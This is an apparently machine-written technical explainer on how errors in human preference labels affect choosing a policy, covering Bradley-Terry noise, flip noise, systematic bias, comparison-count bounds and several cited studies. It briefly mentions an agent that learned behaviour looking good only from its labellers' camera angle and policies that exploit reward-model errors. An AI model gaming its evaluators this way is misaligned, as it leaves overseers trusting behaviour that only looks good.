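# How noise in human preference feedback affects preference-based policy selection

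## Choosing a policy from comparisons, and how errors are modelled

Preference-based policy selection chooses how an automated system should behave by asking people which of two behaviours they like better. Engineers use it when people can recognise good behaviour but nobody can write down a satisfactory score for it. They have used it for video games, simulated robots and, most visibly, chatbots. People make mistakes in these comparisons, and some of those mistakes change which behaviour is chosen, depending on the kind of mistake and on how the answers are used to make the choice.

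Suppose a car can drive itself in three styles, cautious, steady and brisk. Each style is a *policy*, a rule that turns a situation (an amber light, a slow lorry ahead) into an action (brake, overtake). A chatbot's policy likewise turns prompts into answers. Suppose also that a passenger values the steady style at 3.2, the cautious one at 2.2 and the brisk one at 1.0. These values are called *utilities*. Nobody can observe them directly, not even the passenger, but an engineer can show the passenger two short drives and ask which was better. Each recorded answer is a *preference label*. *Policy selection* means using these labels to choose a single policy. The *selection loss* is the difference in utility between the best policy and the chosen one, which is 1.0 if the cautious style is chosen and 2.2 if the brisk one is.

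### Three routes from labels to a policy

Most directly, engineers can ask people to compare policies in pairs, count the answers and keep the winner. The candidates can already exist. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), for example, personalises a system by choosing from a bank of pre-trained policies, because this works nearly as well as further training without the extra computation.

People usually compare samples of the policies' behaviour rather than the policies themselves. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that runs two policies once each and asks a person which of the two recordings (*trajectories*) was better. Each trajectory depends on chance in the environment as well as on the policy. For example, a steady driving policy may hit heavy traffic and produce the worse trajectory, so a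 perfectly accurate answer favours the worse policy. In the labels, this sampling luck looks the same as human error, and it averages out in the same way.

On the second route, engineers describe behaviour by features (average speed, hard braking, distance to the car in front), model utility as a weighted sum of them, and fit the weights to the labels. Novoseller and colleagues count how many times a trajectory passes through each combination of situation and action, use these counts as features, and update a probability distribution over the weights after every answer. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) explain in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that, with a linear utility and a person who never errs, one comparison divides the space of possible weights in two and eliminates one half. If the person can err, the answer only makes that half less likely. This route is attractive because the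 same weights apply to every driving style, so a passenger's comparison of the cautious style with the steady one also provides information about the brisk one. A wrong label in that comparison can therefore distort the estimate for the brisk style too.

The third route trains a policy against a *reward model*, a function fitted to the labels that scores behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran it as three processes side by side:

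1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (one that improves behaviour by trial and error) adjusts the policy towards higher predicted reward.
2. The system cuts pairs of one- to two-second clips from that behaviour and sends them to a person, who marks one as better, marks them as equal, or declines to compare them.
3. A neural network adjusts its scores to fit all the labels so far, and the new scores go back to the first process.

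The contractors in these experiments took an average of three to five seconds per question and compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips per task, which covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. For language models, people compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the fitting step for language models as maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the recorded labels most probable.

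The effect of a wrong label depends on how the policy is chosen. In a duel, it misleads about one pair, while in a fitted utility it slightly shifts the weights used to score every policy, including those nobody compared. Training against a reward model adds a further danger, because it favours whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that scores high only because of errors in the model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) discusses this overoptimisation and gives frequent fresh labels on the current policy as one remedy. Some newer methods for language models, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy directly on the labels without a separate reward model, but they still need a formula for how labels arise from utilities.

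### The Bradley-Terry model and its noise parameter

A plain count of duels needs no theory of error. Fitting weights or a reward model does, and so does any calculation of how many duels are enough. Most work starts from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers option A to option B depends only on the gap between their utilities:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u_A - u_B)}}$$

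*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 for rating chess players. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and the Elo ratings of modern chess are closely related. The formula extends to more than two options, with the chance of choosing each option proportional to e raised to β times its utility. This general form is called *Boltzmann rationality*, after a distribution in statistical physics.

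The factor β is the *rationality coefficient*. At β = 0, the person chooses either option with equal probability, however far apart their utilities are. As β grows, the probability of choosing the option with higher utility approaches 1, however small the gap. Jeon and colleagues point out that in the limit, where the person is never wrong, each label becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option has at least the utility of the other. A single real mistake then rules out the true utilities. At β = 1, the passenger from the example chooses steady over brisk 90% of the time, cautious over brisk 77%, and steady over cautious 73%.

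Many authors write the same model with a *temperature* T = 1/β, so a higher temperature means noisier answers. Under the model, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer equals the utility gap divided by T, so going from T = 1 to another T raises the odds to the power 1/T. For example, suppose a person gets a pair right 90% of the time at T = 1, which is odds of 9 to 1. At T = 2 the odds fall to the square root of 9, or 3 to 1, so the same person gets the pair right 75% of the time. An easy pair, right 99% of the time at T = 1, drops to 91% at T = 2, and a hard one drops from 60% to 55%. At T = 10, accuracy on the 90% pair falls to about 55%, which is close to guessing.

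The formula depends only on the product of β and the utility gap, so doubling every utility and halving β changes no probability. Novoseller and colleagues use this freedom to absorb a similar constant into the utilities, and much work on language models leaves β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating β separately requires calibration questions for which the true reward is known. A statement such as "the annotators had β = 1" therefore has no meaning without a fixed scale for the utilities. Accuracy on a stated pair can be compared across experiments with different reward scales, but values of β cannot.

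### Errors that do not fade

People labelling comparisons sometimes press the wrong key, look away, or misread which side is which, and they do so on easy pairs as well as hard ones. Bradley-Terry doesn't account for these mistakes on easy pairs, where it predicts almost no errors. The simplest model of them is *flip noise*, in which each label is reversed with probability η, the *flip rate*, regardless of the options.

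Flips can sit on top of Bradley-Terry errors. Write e for the chance that the person's judgement is wrong under the formula above. The recorded label is wrong if the judgement was wrong and stayed as it was, or if it was right and got reversed. Adding the two cases gives the *pair error*, the total chance that the answer names the worse option:

$$\varepsilon = e\,(1-\eta) + (1-e)\,\eta = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,e$$

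Christiano and colleagues used a *mixture* model, in which the person answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula 90% of the time and picks uniformly at random otherwise. They reasoned that human raters have a constant probability of error, which does not fall to zero as the difference in reward becomes extreme. Kaufmann and colleagues liken this to Huber's contamination model, in which a fraction of the data comes from an unrelated source.

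When there are only two options, the mixture and flip models are equivalent, but their noise rates differ. A random guess is right half the time, so a 10% chance of guessing gives the labels the same probabilities as a 5% flip rate. "Ten per cent noise" can therefore mean a flip rate of either 5% or 10%, and the conversion changes when there are more than two possible answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025), for instance, a noise level of 0.1 means that 10% of the feedback is drawn uniformly from several grades, and some of those draws match the correct grade by chance.

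The table gives the pair error for each kind of noise as the utility gap grows. The "Flips only" column is for a person who judges perfectly but whose labels flip one time in ten.

| Utility gap | Bradley-Terry, T = 1 | Bradley-Terry, T = 2 | Flips only, η = 10% | Mixture: T = 1, with 10% guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 43.8% | 10% | 39.0% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 37.8% | 10% | 29.2% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 10% | 15.7% |
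| 4 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 10% | 6.6% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 1.8% | 10% | 5.0% |

A higher temperature makes the Bradley-Terry error rate fall more slowly as the gap between returns grows, but it still falls. With flips, the error rate never falls, and with the mixture it levels off at 5%. Bradley-Terry makes errors more likely in close comparisons, and some simulations confine errors to them. The *scripted teacher* in *PB²* (2025), a program that answers comparisons from a known reward, labels at random when two returns are nearly equal and correctly otherwise.

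The shape of the error curve matters for selection because choosing the worse policy does little harm when the two are close in quality. Suppose a single answer decides between two policies. The expected selection loss is then the gap between them times the probability of error. Under Bradley-Terry with β = 1, this product peaks at about 0.28, for a gap near 1.3, and then declines because the error probability falls faster than the gap grows. With a constant 10% flip rate, the expected loss is a tenth of the gap, so it grows without limit, from 0.2 at a gap of 2 to 0.8 at a gap of 8. Two groups of annotators with the same overall error rate can therefore cause very different expected losses.

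The shape also affects fitting. Maximum likelihood penalizes each label by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If someone misclicks on a pair with a gap of 8, the penalty under plain Bradley-Terry is 8.0, and the easiest way to reduce it is to move the two scores closer together. Under the mixture, the penalty for the same misclick is 3.0 and hardly rises as the gap grows. A small allowance for guessing therefore keeps a few careless answers from shrinking real differences between scores.

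A slightly older alternative to Bradley-Terry is the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 model, in which a person forms an impression of each option, equal to its utility plus a normally distributed error, and picks the option with the larger impression. Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar. For example, if a person prefers steady to cautious 75% of the time and cautious to brisk 75% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that they will prefer steady to brisk 90% of the time, and Thurstone's model predicts 91%. (The linear rule that Novoseller and colleagues use for their proofs, where probability rises in a straight line with the utility gap, predicts 100%.) The two curves separate only in the tails. If both of the smaller preferences are 95%, Bradley-Terry predicts that the person will choose brisk over steady about 0.28% of the time, and Thurstone's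 model predicts about 0.05%. Few datasets could reveal this difference, and even a modest flip rate would hide it.

### Random error, systematic error and disagreement

Every wrong answer so far has been accidental, but labels also depart from a single set of utilities for other reasons, and β does not distinguish between these causes. Suppose engineers collect 100 labels comparing steady with brisk driving, and 70 favour steady. With β = 1, a Bradley-Terry fit gives a utility gap of 0.85, the natural logarithm of 70/30, whichever of the following produced the labels.

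- One passenger gave all 100 answers, really does prefer the steady style by a modest margin, and slipped 30 times. This is *random error*. More answers will settle the matter, and settle it correctly.
- A hundred passengers answered once each. Seventy like the steady style, thirty like the brisk one, and nobody slipped. This is *disagreement*. More answers will pin the share at 70% and go no further.
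- Every passenger would prefer the brisk style on a real ride, but the clips come from a camera angle that makes steady driving look better than it feels, and 70 of the 100 fell for it. This is *systematic error*, which leans the same way each time. More answers make the wrong choice firmer.

A misleading fitted gap is hardest to notice when labellers disagree. A gap of 0.85 suggests a mild preference, although all hundred labellers may feel strongly. The gap also doesn't measure how much each side cares. If the seventy would each gain 1 unit of utility from steady driving and the thirty would each lose 5, the brisk style is better in total, by 150 to 70, but no number of yes-or-no labels will show this. Kaufmann and colleagues describe learning each labeller's preferences separately or learning a single model of the group's average, and say that the second is more common.

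Systematic error has many documented forms. Kaufmann and colleagues list several from psychology: the wording of a question shifts the answer (framing), the beginning and end of a clip count for more than the middle, and earlier examples pull later judgements towards them (anchoring). They cite evidence that people who judge chatbots favour assertive answers over factual ones, since checking facts takes outside help. They also cite a case much like the camera in the example, in which an agent learned behaviour that looked good only from the angle its labellers saw. Showing each pair in both orders would cancel a bias towards whichever clip comes first, but not a bias towards assertive answers.

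The boundaries between kinds of error are not always clear. Fatigue makes answers more random late in a session, so the noise falls on whichever pairs come last. Kaufmann and colleagues also report psychological research indicating that people often construct a preference while answering, in which case there may be no settled utility from which the answer could deviate. Some feedback looks erratic however it is interpreted. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) collected real-time feedback from 50 evaluators, and nearly identical stretches of behaviour received very different values.

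Apparent noise can also come from a fault in the engineer's definition of utility. *RoDiF* (2026), following earlier work by Knox and colleagues, describes a task that gives a reward only when the robot reaches a goal. Two clips that both miss the goal have the same total reward, even if the robot moves towards the goal in the first and away from it in the second. A careful person always picks the first, but Bradley-Terry applied to total reward gives each clip a probability of one half for any value of β, so consistent choices look like guesses. Knox and colleagues proposed measuring each step by how it compares with the best available action instead of by the reward collected so far, and *RoDiF* adopts a related form of this measure.

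Random error calls for more labels, disagreement for a decision about whose preferences count, systematic error for a better question or a better view, and the misfit for a different utility. An engineer who sees only a low fitted β cannot tell which remedy is needed, and the usual response, buying more labels, works only for random error.

### The case for the Boltzmann form, and the case against

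The whole calculation depends on the Bradley-Terry curve, which is used partly for convenience. Its formula is short and its gradient has a closed form, which a fitting procedure needs. Hamilton and colleagues also justify it by its simplicity. They give each option a positive strength and require that the probability of preferring A to B be one half when the strengths are equal and approach 0 or 1 as one strength dwarfs the other. The function that meets these requirements with the fewest arithmetic operations is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths, which is Bradley-Terry. The requirement about extremes is the argument's weak point, because it assumes that people never err on lopsided pairs. Christiano and colleagues dropped that assumption when they added random guessing.

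Another argument starts from maximum entropy, the principle of assuming as little as possible beyond what one knows. Jeon and colleagues consider a person who *satisfices*, meaning that on average they pick an option within some slack of the best. Of the many patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, and more slack gives a smaller β. Hamilton and colleagues give a companion result for ratings, where the maximum-entropy probabilities that reproduce each item's number of wins are the Bradley-Terry ones. They add that R. Duncan Luce, whose choice axiom is another classic derivation of the model, doubted that entropy applied to human choice. His doubt seems fair, because maximum entropy is a way to choose assumptions when nothing else is known about the errors, and psychologists know quite a lot about them.

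The argument from bounded effort is more of a claim about people. Looking for the best option takes work, and the returns diminish, so it is sensible to stop early and sometimes miss the best option. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) has an example in which someone draws numbers at random, keeps the largest, and pays 0.02 per draw. The best policy is to stop after 35 draws, even though a thirty-sixth might have been larger. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarises a result in this tradition by Ortega and Braun that an agent that starts out indifferent and has a limited amount of energy for finding out which action is best will choose by the Boltzmann rule, with β as the amount of energy. If β is effort, there is little reason to expect it to be the same for everybody, or for the same person at different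 times.

A fourth line of support, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, does not single out the logistic curve when people compare only pairs. The principle requires that the odds between two options not depend on what else is on offer. The 2018 paper on inverse reinforcement learning states that Boltzmann choice violates it, whereas Kaufmann and colleagues and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, state that Boltzmann choice satisfies it. The latter view is correct, because every other option cancels in the ratio of two choice probabilities. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, shows that independence and a few other axioms together leave the Boltzmann rule as the only possibility, but the proof needs at least three options. With two, any increasing function of the gap satisfies his independence condition on choices. Pitis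 also offers the axioms as a guide to how an agent should choose, which he distinguishes from Luce's aim of describing how people do choose. The logistic curve for pairs would be supported if odds multiply from one pair to the next, so that someone who prefers A to B at 3 to 1 and B to C at 3 to 1 prefers A to C at 9 to 1, and this can be tested empirically.

Lindner and El-Assady (2022) make the best-known objection in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, arguing that most methods wrongly treat people as noisy but unbiased. How someone gives feedback depends on personality and expertise, on the setting (a doctor may check an AI system's output more carefully than someone with a phone), and on time, since people learn, tire and lose interest. They consider one benchmark of scripted teachers a step towards realism. By their account, these teachers make systematic mistakes, skip some questions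 or overweight the end of a clip, but the benchmark is not based on human data. They acknowledge that the simple model persists because it keeps the learning problem tractable, and that realistic models will probably make the problem harder.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a symmetric error around the true utility cannot reproduce framing effects, loss aversion, anchoring or the misjudging of high and low probabilities, because these biases are systematic departures from the best choice. They also cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that is an obstacle to learning the biases from the same data as the preferences. Even a preference for simpler explanations does not separate the plausible account of a person's behaviour from absurd ones that fit equally well, such as the hypothesis that the person is trying to get the *worst* outcome.

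The Bradley-Terry formula has a small version of that problem. Reversing the sign of every utility and of β leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so a passenger who likes steady driving and mostly answers correctly produces the same labels as one who hates it and mostly answers wrongly. Engineers exclude the second passenger by requiring β to be positive. This assumption is sound for nearly everyone, but no quantity of labels could confirm it, and it can be false when people make a systematic error on one particular kind of pair, such as a confident wrong answer against a hesitant right one.

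## Theory: how many comparisons a correct choice needs

A person with a positive β names the better of two policies more than half the time. If that holds for every pair, an engineer can find the best policy by asking enough questions and using a good rule to turn the answers into a choice. Extra answers do not help if the rule is bad. The number of questions needed depends on the rule, how far the person's accuracy is above one half, and how many policies are being compared.

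### Two policies and a majority vote

Let p be the chance that one answer names the better policy, which is 1 minus the pair error. The engineer collects n independent answers and keeps the policy with more votes. This goes wrong only if half or fewer of the answers are right, although on average a fraction p of them should be. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of independent observations falls short of its expected value by a given amount. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, state it for sums of yes-or-no outcomes, and for a majority vote it becomes

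$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \le e^{-2n\,(p-1/2)^2}$$

Suppose the engineer accepts a risk δ of choosing the worse policy. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives a number of answers that is always enough:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,(p-\tfrac12)^2}$$

The bound is inversely proportional to the square of the *margin* p − 1/2, so halving the margin quadruples the bound. The table lists the bound for a 5% risk of a wrong choice, alongside two other counts.

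| Chance of a right answer | Hoeffding bound | Exact number for a majority vote | Average number if the engineer stops at a clear lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 75% | 24 | 9 | 5.6 |
| 55% | 600 | about 270 | about 136 |

The Hoeffding bound overestimates how many comparisons are needed. The third column gives the exact figures, calculated from the binomial distribution. For the last column, the engineer stops as soon as one policy is ahead by 2, 3 or 15 votes respectively. This roughly halves the number of comparisons for the hard pair, because in many runs one policy reaches the required lead early. But the right lead depends on p, which the engineer usually doesn't know.

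The Bradley-Terry model connects p to the utility gap Δ. Near a gap of zero its curve is almost straight, with p − 1/2 ≈ βΔ/4, and substituting this into the bound gives

$$n \approx \frac{8\ln(1/\delta)}{(\beta\Delta)^2} = \frac{8\,T^2\ln(1/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

Doubling the temperature therefore quadruples the number of answers. For the passenger's steady and cautious driving styles, whose utilities differ by 1.0, the bound without the approximation is 29 answers at T = 1, 100 at T = 2 and 388 at T = 4.

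Doubling T quadruples the number of answers needed to be sure about a given pair, but only doubles the worst expected selection loss for a fixed number of answers. The loss grows more slowly because the engineer mostly confuses policies that are close in quality, and choosing the worse of two close policies loses little. Under a normal approximation with n answers, the worst expected loss is about 0.34T/√n, which occurs when the gap between the policies is about 1.5T/√n. With 100 answers, the worst expected loss is 0.034 at T = 1 and 0.068 at T = 2.

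Flips act on the margin directly. The formula for the pair error, ε = η + (1 − 2η)e, rearranges to

$$\tfrac12 - \varepsilon = (1-2\eta)\left(\tfrac12 - e\right)$$

so a flip rate η shrinks every margin by the factor 1 − 2η and multiplies the need for answers by 1/(1 − 2η)². That factor is 1.6 at η = 0.1, 2.8 at η = 0.2 and 25 at η = 0.4. The comparison of steady with cautious goes from 29 answers to 78 at η = 0.2. As long as η stays below one half, flips never change which policy the majority tends to favour. Some loss functions for training undo the shrinkage when the engineer knows η, but they can't recover the lost information, so the extra labels are still necessary.

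### Several policies

With K policies, the best one has K − 1 rivals, and losing to any of them may eliminate it. To keep the total risk at δ, the engineer can allow each match a risk of δ/(K − 1). This adds few answers per match, because the bound depends only on the logarithm of the risk. With ten policies and a 75% chance that each answer in the best policy's matches is right, each match needs 42 answers instead of 24.

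The choice of matches matters more. Playing all 45 pairs takes 1,890 answers, while dropping the loser after each match takes only nine matches and 378 answers. Neither figure depends on how the nine policies other than the best compare with each other.

*Racing* saves more answers by letting easy matches end early. Each candidate stays in the race until the answers so far rule it out. With the three driving styles at T = 1, steady needs 35 answers to beat cautious but only 12 to beat brisk, for a total of 47. If both matches had to be the same length, they would need 70. A real race takes somewhat more than 47 because the engineer doesn't know the gaps and checks the score repeatedly, and each check is another chance to eliminate the best policy by mistake. Busa-Fekete and colleagues built a preference-based search for policies around racing. Novoseller and colleagues list work by Busa-Fekete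 among the methods that adjust a policy's parameters directly instead of first estimating utilities.

If the two best policies are nearly equal, telling them apart can use most of the comparison budget for almost no gain, so it makes sense to accept any policy within some tolerance of the best. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, cite work by Falahatgar and colleagues in which the number of comparisons needed depends on this tolerance.

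*Dueling bandits* are a related problem. In each round the learner picks two options and sees one noisy answer, and it is usually scored by the *regret* summed over every option it showed. That sum matters to a passenger who has to sit through the test drives, but an engineer testing in a simulator cares only about the policy chosen at the end. Agnihotri and colleagues adopt the engineer's goal.

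*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies duels in which the best action depends on the situation. Its algorithm keeps every preference model that remains close enough to its running predictions on past questions, and works out which action each model ranks first in the current situation. It asks for a preference only when these actions differ. The number of questions then grows at most as d²/g², apart from slower-growing factors, where g is the smallest preference for the best action over any other, across all situations, and d measures the complexity of the class of models. If g is tiny, the guarantee is no better than asking in every round. Noise also affects the rule for discarding models, which contains a term that grows roughly as the inverse square of the slope of the curve from gap to probability.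 The algorithm therefore discards fewer models when the curve is flatter.

This bound depends on the complexity of the models, not on the number of situations, because an answer in one situation also gives information about the others. Fitting feature weights helps in the same way. If five weights determine the utilities of a thousand driving styles, the engineer has to learn only five numbers. The comparisons still have to vary the right features because, as Novoseller and colleagues point out, an answer gives information only about the *difference* between two trajectories. If both test drives brake equally hard, the passenger's choice gives no information about the weight on braking, however reliable the passenger is.

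Sekhari and colleagues also assume that preferences are transitive, meaning that whenever A beats B and B beats C, A beats C. This guarantees a best action in every situation. Without transitivity, there may be no best action, and if three policies beat each other in a circle, the winner of a knockout depends on which two are compared first.

### When the winner stays on

The *winner-stays* rule compares the current favourite with a random challenger and keeps whichever policy the user prefers in that single comparison. It needs no tallies or model, and it serves as a baseline in simulations of users choosing among policies. If every answer is correct, the rule finds the best policy and keeps it, but with noisy answers it never settles on one, because a single wrong answer can replace the best policy.

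Suppose there are K policies and every comparison that involves the best one has pair error ε. While the best policy holds the title, it loses it with probability ε in each round. While another policy holds it, the best one is the challenger with probability 1/(K − 1) and then wins with probability 1 − ε. It therefore regains the title with probability

$$a = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{K-1}$$

In the long run it must gain the title as often as it loses it. If s is the share of rounds in which it holds the title, then (1 − s)a = sε, and so

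$$s = \frac{a}{a+\varepsilon}$$

For ten policies, this share is 92% at ε = 0.01, 50% at ε = 0.1 and 25% at ε = 0.25. At ε = 0.1, starting from a random favourite, the chance that the best policy is the current favourite is within half a percentage point of its limit after 20 answers, and the next thousand answers add essentially nothing.

At ε = 0.25, a knockout of nine long matches, using 378 answers in total, finds the best of ten policies at least 95% of the time. Winner-stays finds it 25% of the time with the same number of answers, because one wrong answer can replace the current winner and all the earlier evidence is then discarded. To be the current winner 95% of the time, the best policy would have to lose fewer than one match in 172, which again requires about 42 answers per match.

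Under the Bradley-Terry model, each policy's long-run share is proportional to e^{βu}, where u is its utility. With these shares, the title passes from any policy A to any policy B exactly as often as it passes back, so the shares don't change. In the long run, winner-stays therefore chooses policies by the Boltzmann rule, with the person's own temperature. For the three driving styles at T = 1, steady holds the title 68% of the time, cautious 25% and brisk 7%, with an expected selection loss of 0.41. At T = 2 the loss is 0.69, compared with 1.07 for picking a style at random.

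An engineer who recorded how long each policy spent as the current winner could choose the one with the longest total time, which under Bradley-Terry would eventually be the best policy. This method fails under some other patterns of error. Suppose again that there are ten policies and ε = 0.25, and that the second-best policy always beats the other eight. The second-best policy is then the current winner 46% of the time, compared with 25% for the best, even though the best would win three-quarters of direct comparisons between the two on average.

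*Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (El Bakkali El Kadi, Bouftini and colleagues, 2026) proves that a method similar to winner-stays does converge. The method starts from one setting of a system's parameters, makes a small random change, asks for one comparison, and keeps the change if it is preferred. A wrong answer does little damage because the challenger is almost identical to the current favourite, and the proof uses smaller steps when more comparisons are planned. But when the candidates are a list of ready-made policies, one wrong answer can replace the best with the worst.

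If every answer has at least a fixed margin m, the bound on the number of comparisons is proportional to k/(m²g²). The search counts as finished when the slope of the objective is below g on average, so it may end at a flat place that isn't the best policy available. Here k is the number of directions in parameter space that affect the result. It replaces the total number of parameters, which can be much larger. The algorithm doesn't need to be told which directions matter, because changes in the others don't affect the comparison.

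Assuming a fixed margin is optimistic for small steps, because the two options are nearly tied every time. El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues therefore analyse a second case, in which answers become less reliable as the gap closes, and the bound rises to k²/g⁴. Halving the tolerance g now multiplies the comparisons by 16 instead of 4. This second bound assumes that each answer comes with a confidence score that is usually close to zero near a tie. It doesn't cover plain Bradley-Terry labels, because a person who can only say "left" or "right" gives a full-strength answer even when guessing.

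### A rater who may not know the right utilities

Engineers often start with a stock of old labels and can collect only a few new ones. Agnihotri and colleagues analyse this case and describe the rater's competence with two numbers, β and a second, written κ here, that measures how well the rater knows the true utilities. The rater answers using their own feature weights, which equal the true weights plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1/κ in each weight.

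A low κ therefore produces a systematic error: one fixed misunderstanding affects every answer, however large β is.

The method starts by turning the old labels into a probability distribution over the weights and over the way the environment responds to actions. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw two complete guesses from the distribution.
2. Compute the best policy for each guess.
3. Run each policy once and ask the rater which trajectory was better.
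4. Update the distribution with the answer.

At the end, the algorithm returns the best policy for the most probable guess. The analysis assumes a finite set of situations and actions, episodes of fixed length, and answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The practical version of the algorithm takes β and κ as inputs, so it doesn't estimate the rater's competence.

The bound on the selection loss falls as one over the square root of the number of new questions, so halving it takes four times as many. The old labels multiply it by √q, where q limits the chance that a policy built from those labels alone fails to be the best:

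$$q = 2e^{-N(1+\gamma)^2} + e^{-N(1-\gamma)^3/4}$$

N is the number of old labels and γ is an upper limit on the rater's error rate. With 100 old labels, √q is about 0.21 at γ = 0.5 and about 0.0001 at γ = 0.1. In theory, then, 100 old labels from an accurate rater are as useful as a very large number of new questions.

The bound needs caution when κ is low. The formula for γ appears to have a sign error in the term for the rater's knowledge. As printed, it gives a rater who knows less a smaller upper limit on errors, but the preceding step of the proof implies the opposite sign. With that correction, γ is small only if the rater's misunderstanding is too slight to outweigh the smallest utility gap in the old data. If the misunderstanding does outweigh that gap, a higher β increases errors because the rater gives the wrong answer more consistently.

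The proof counts an answer as an error when it contradicts the rater's own scores, rather than the true scores. If steady driving is truly better but a rater's weights favour cautious driving, every carefully considered answer will favour cautious driving, and asking this rater more questions will not reveal the mistake. Yet for any fixed κ, the bound shrinks to zero as the number of questions grows. It is hard to see how that can hold for this rater, so the result is best read as applying to raters whose utilities are nearly right.

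The experiments vary the competence of simulated raters in two small simulated tasks: RiverSwim, where an agent has to swim against a current to reach the larger reward, and MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Over five runs per setting, the selection loss fell substantially as κ, β or the number of old labels increased, even for a rater with β = 5, whom Agnihotri and colleagues call mediocre. The method also beat two earlier ones, the dueling algorithm of Novoseller and colleagues and another, but the other started without the old labels. A further test on image generation used a perfect simulated rater for the new questions, so it doesn't show the effect of noise in that phase.

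Agnihotri and colleagues suggest ways to estimate β from data, such as maximum likelihood. They concede that κ can't really be estimated, because one rater in one environment provides only one draw of the misunderstanding.

### Choosing among very many answers

A language model can produce a practically unlimited number of answers to a prompt, so training it on preferences resembles choosing from a huge list in which most candidates have no labels. Aouad and colleagues model it this way. Each possible answer has a utility drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the engineer has M comparisons and a limit D on how far the new policy may move from the original model. (D is a *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) If each answer in the pool is relevant to a given prompt with probability r, the average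 gain in utility satisfies

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \ln(1+2rM)\}}$$

The logarithm arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of m draws from a normal distribution lies only about σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. In this bound, √(ln M) rises by only 40% when M increases from 600 to 300,000.

The ceiling is the same with noisy labels as with perfect ones, but the proof assumes the policy has access to the true utilities of all the labelled answers, so it can't show how much noise reduces performance. A second part of the theorem does address that. If about √(2M) answers are compared once in every possible pair and ranked by their share of wins, each share averages many labels. Random errors therefore cancel, and the loss from noise disappears as M grows, though perhaps slowly. With 300,000 comparisons and T = σ, the proof's upper bound on this loss is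 more than 30,000 standard deviations, which is too large to be informative. The real loss is surely far smaller, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

In their experiment, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them into 300,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on the labels. In the noisy condition, they drew each label from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. They tested the smaller models on 128 new prompts by *best-of-N* selection, in which the policy samples up to 8,192 answers and returns the one with the highest score.

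The gain still grew roughly as √(ln M). For the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a curve of this form explained 99.2% of the variation without noise and 95.1% with it. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 98.9% and 96.3%. With noise, a plain logarithm fitted the smallest model's results about equally well (95.4%), so the exact form is uncertain, but the data rule out growth proportional to √M, which explained under 78% of the variation in the noisy runs. Aouad and colleagues suggest that with noisy labels, more data is needed for the predicted pattern to appear clearly.

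The fit statistics describe the shape of the curve, not how much utility is lost to noise at a given M. Noise could lower the curve without changing its shape. The theory suggests that the loss is modest. If noise acts like dividing the number of labels by a constant, the logarithm makes the effect of that constant small. For example, losing three quarters of 300,000 labels would reduce √(ln M) by about 6%.

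The errors in the experiment came from the Bradley-Terry model, so they fell mostly on close pairs. A uniform flip rate of 33.6% would shrink all margins by two thirds, so easy and hard pairs alike would need about 9 times as many answers. The experiment did not test uniform flips or human labels.

### What the guarantees assume about errors

All of these results assume that the better option keeps the advantage on average despite errors. Novoseller and colleagues assume in their proof that the noise has an expected value of zero, whatever has happened so far. Sekhari and colleagues require symmetry, meaning that swapping the two options swaps their probabilities. A majority vote only needs p to exceed one half. If a misleading camera angle lowers p to 0.45, the same Hoeffding bound applies in reverse, and a majority vote over 600 answers chooses the *worse* policy at least 95% of the time.

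Randomising the order of the clips cancels a bias towards one side, but the labels still lose information. Suppose someone picks the left-hand clip without looking 30% of the time and otherwise answers correctly 70% of the time. If the better policy is always on the right, only 49% of the answers are correct. Randomising the sides raises this to 64%, so the majority now favours the better policy. The margin above 50% is 0.14, compared with 0.20 for an attentive person, so the engineer needs about twice as many answers.

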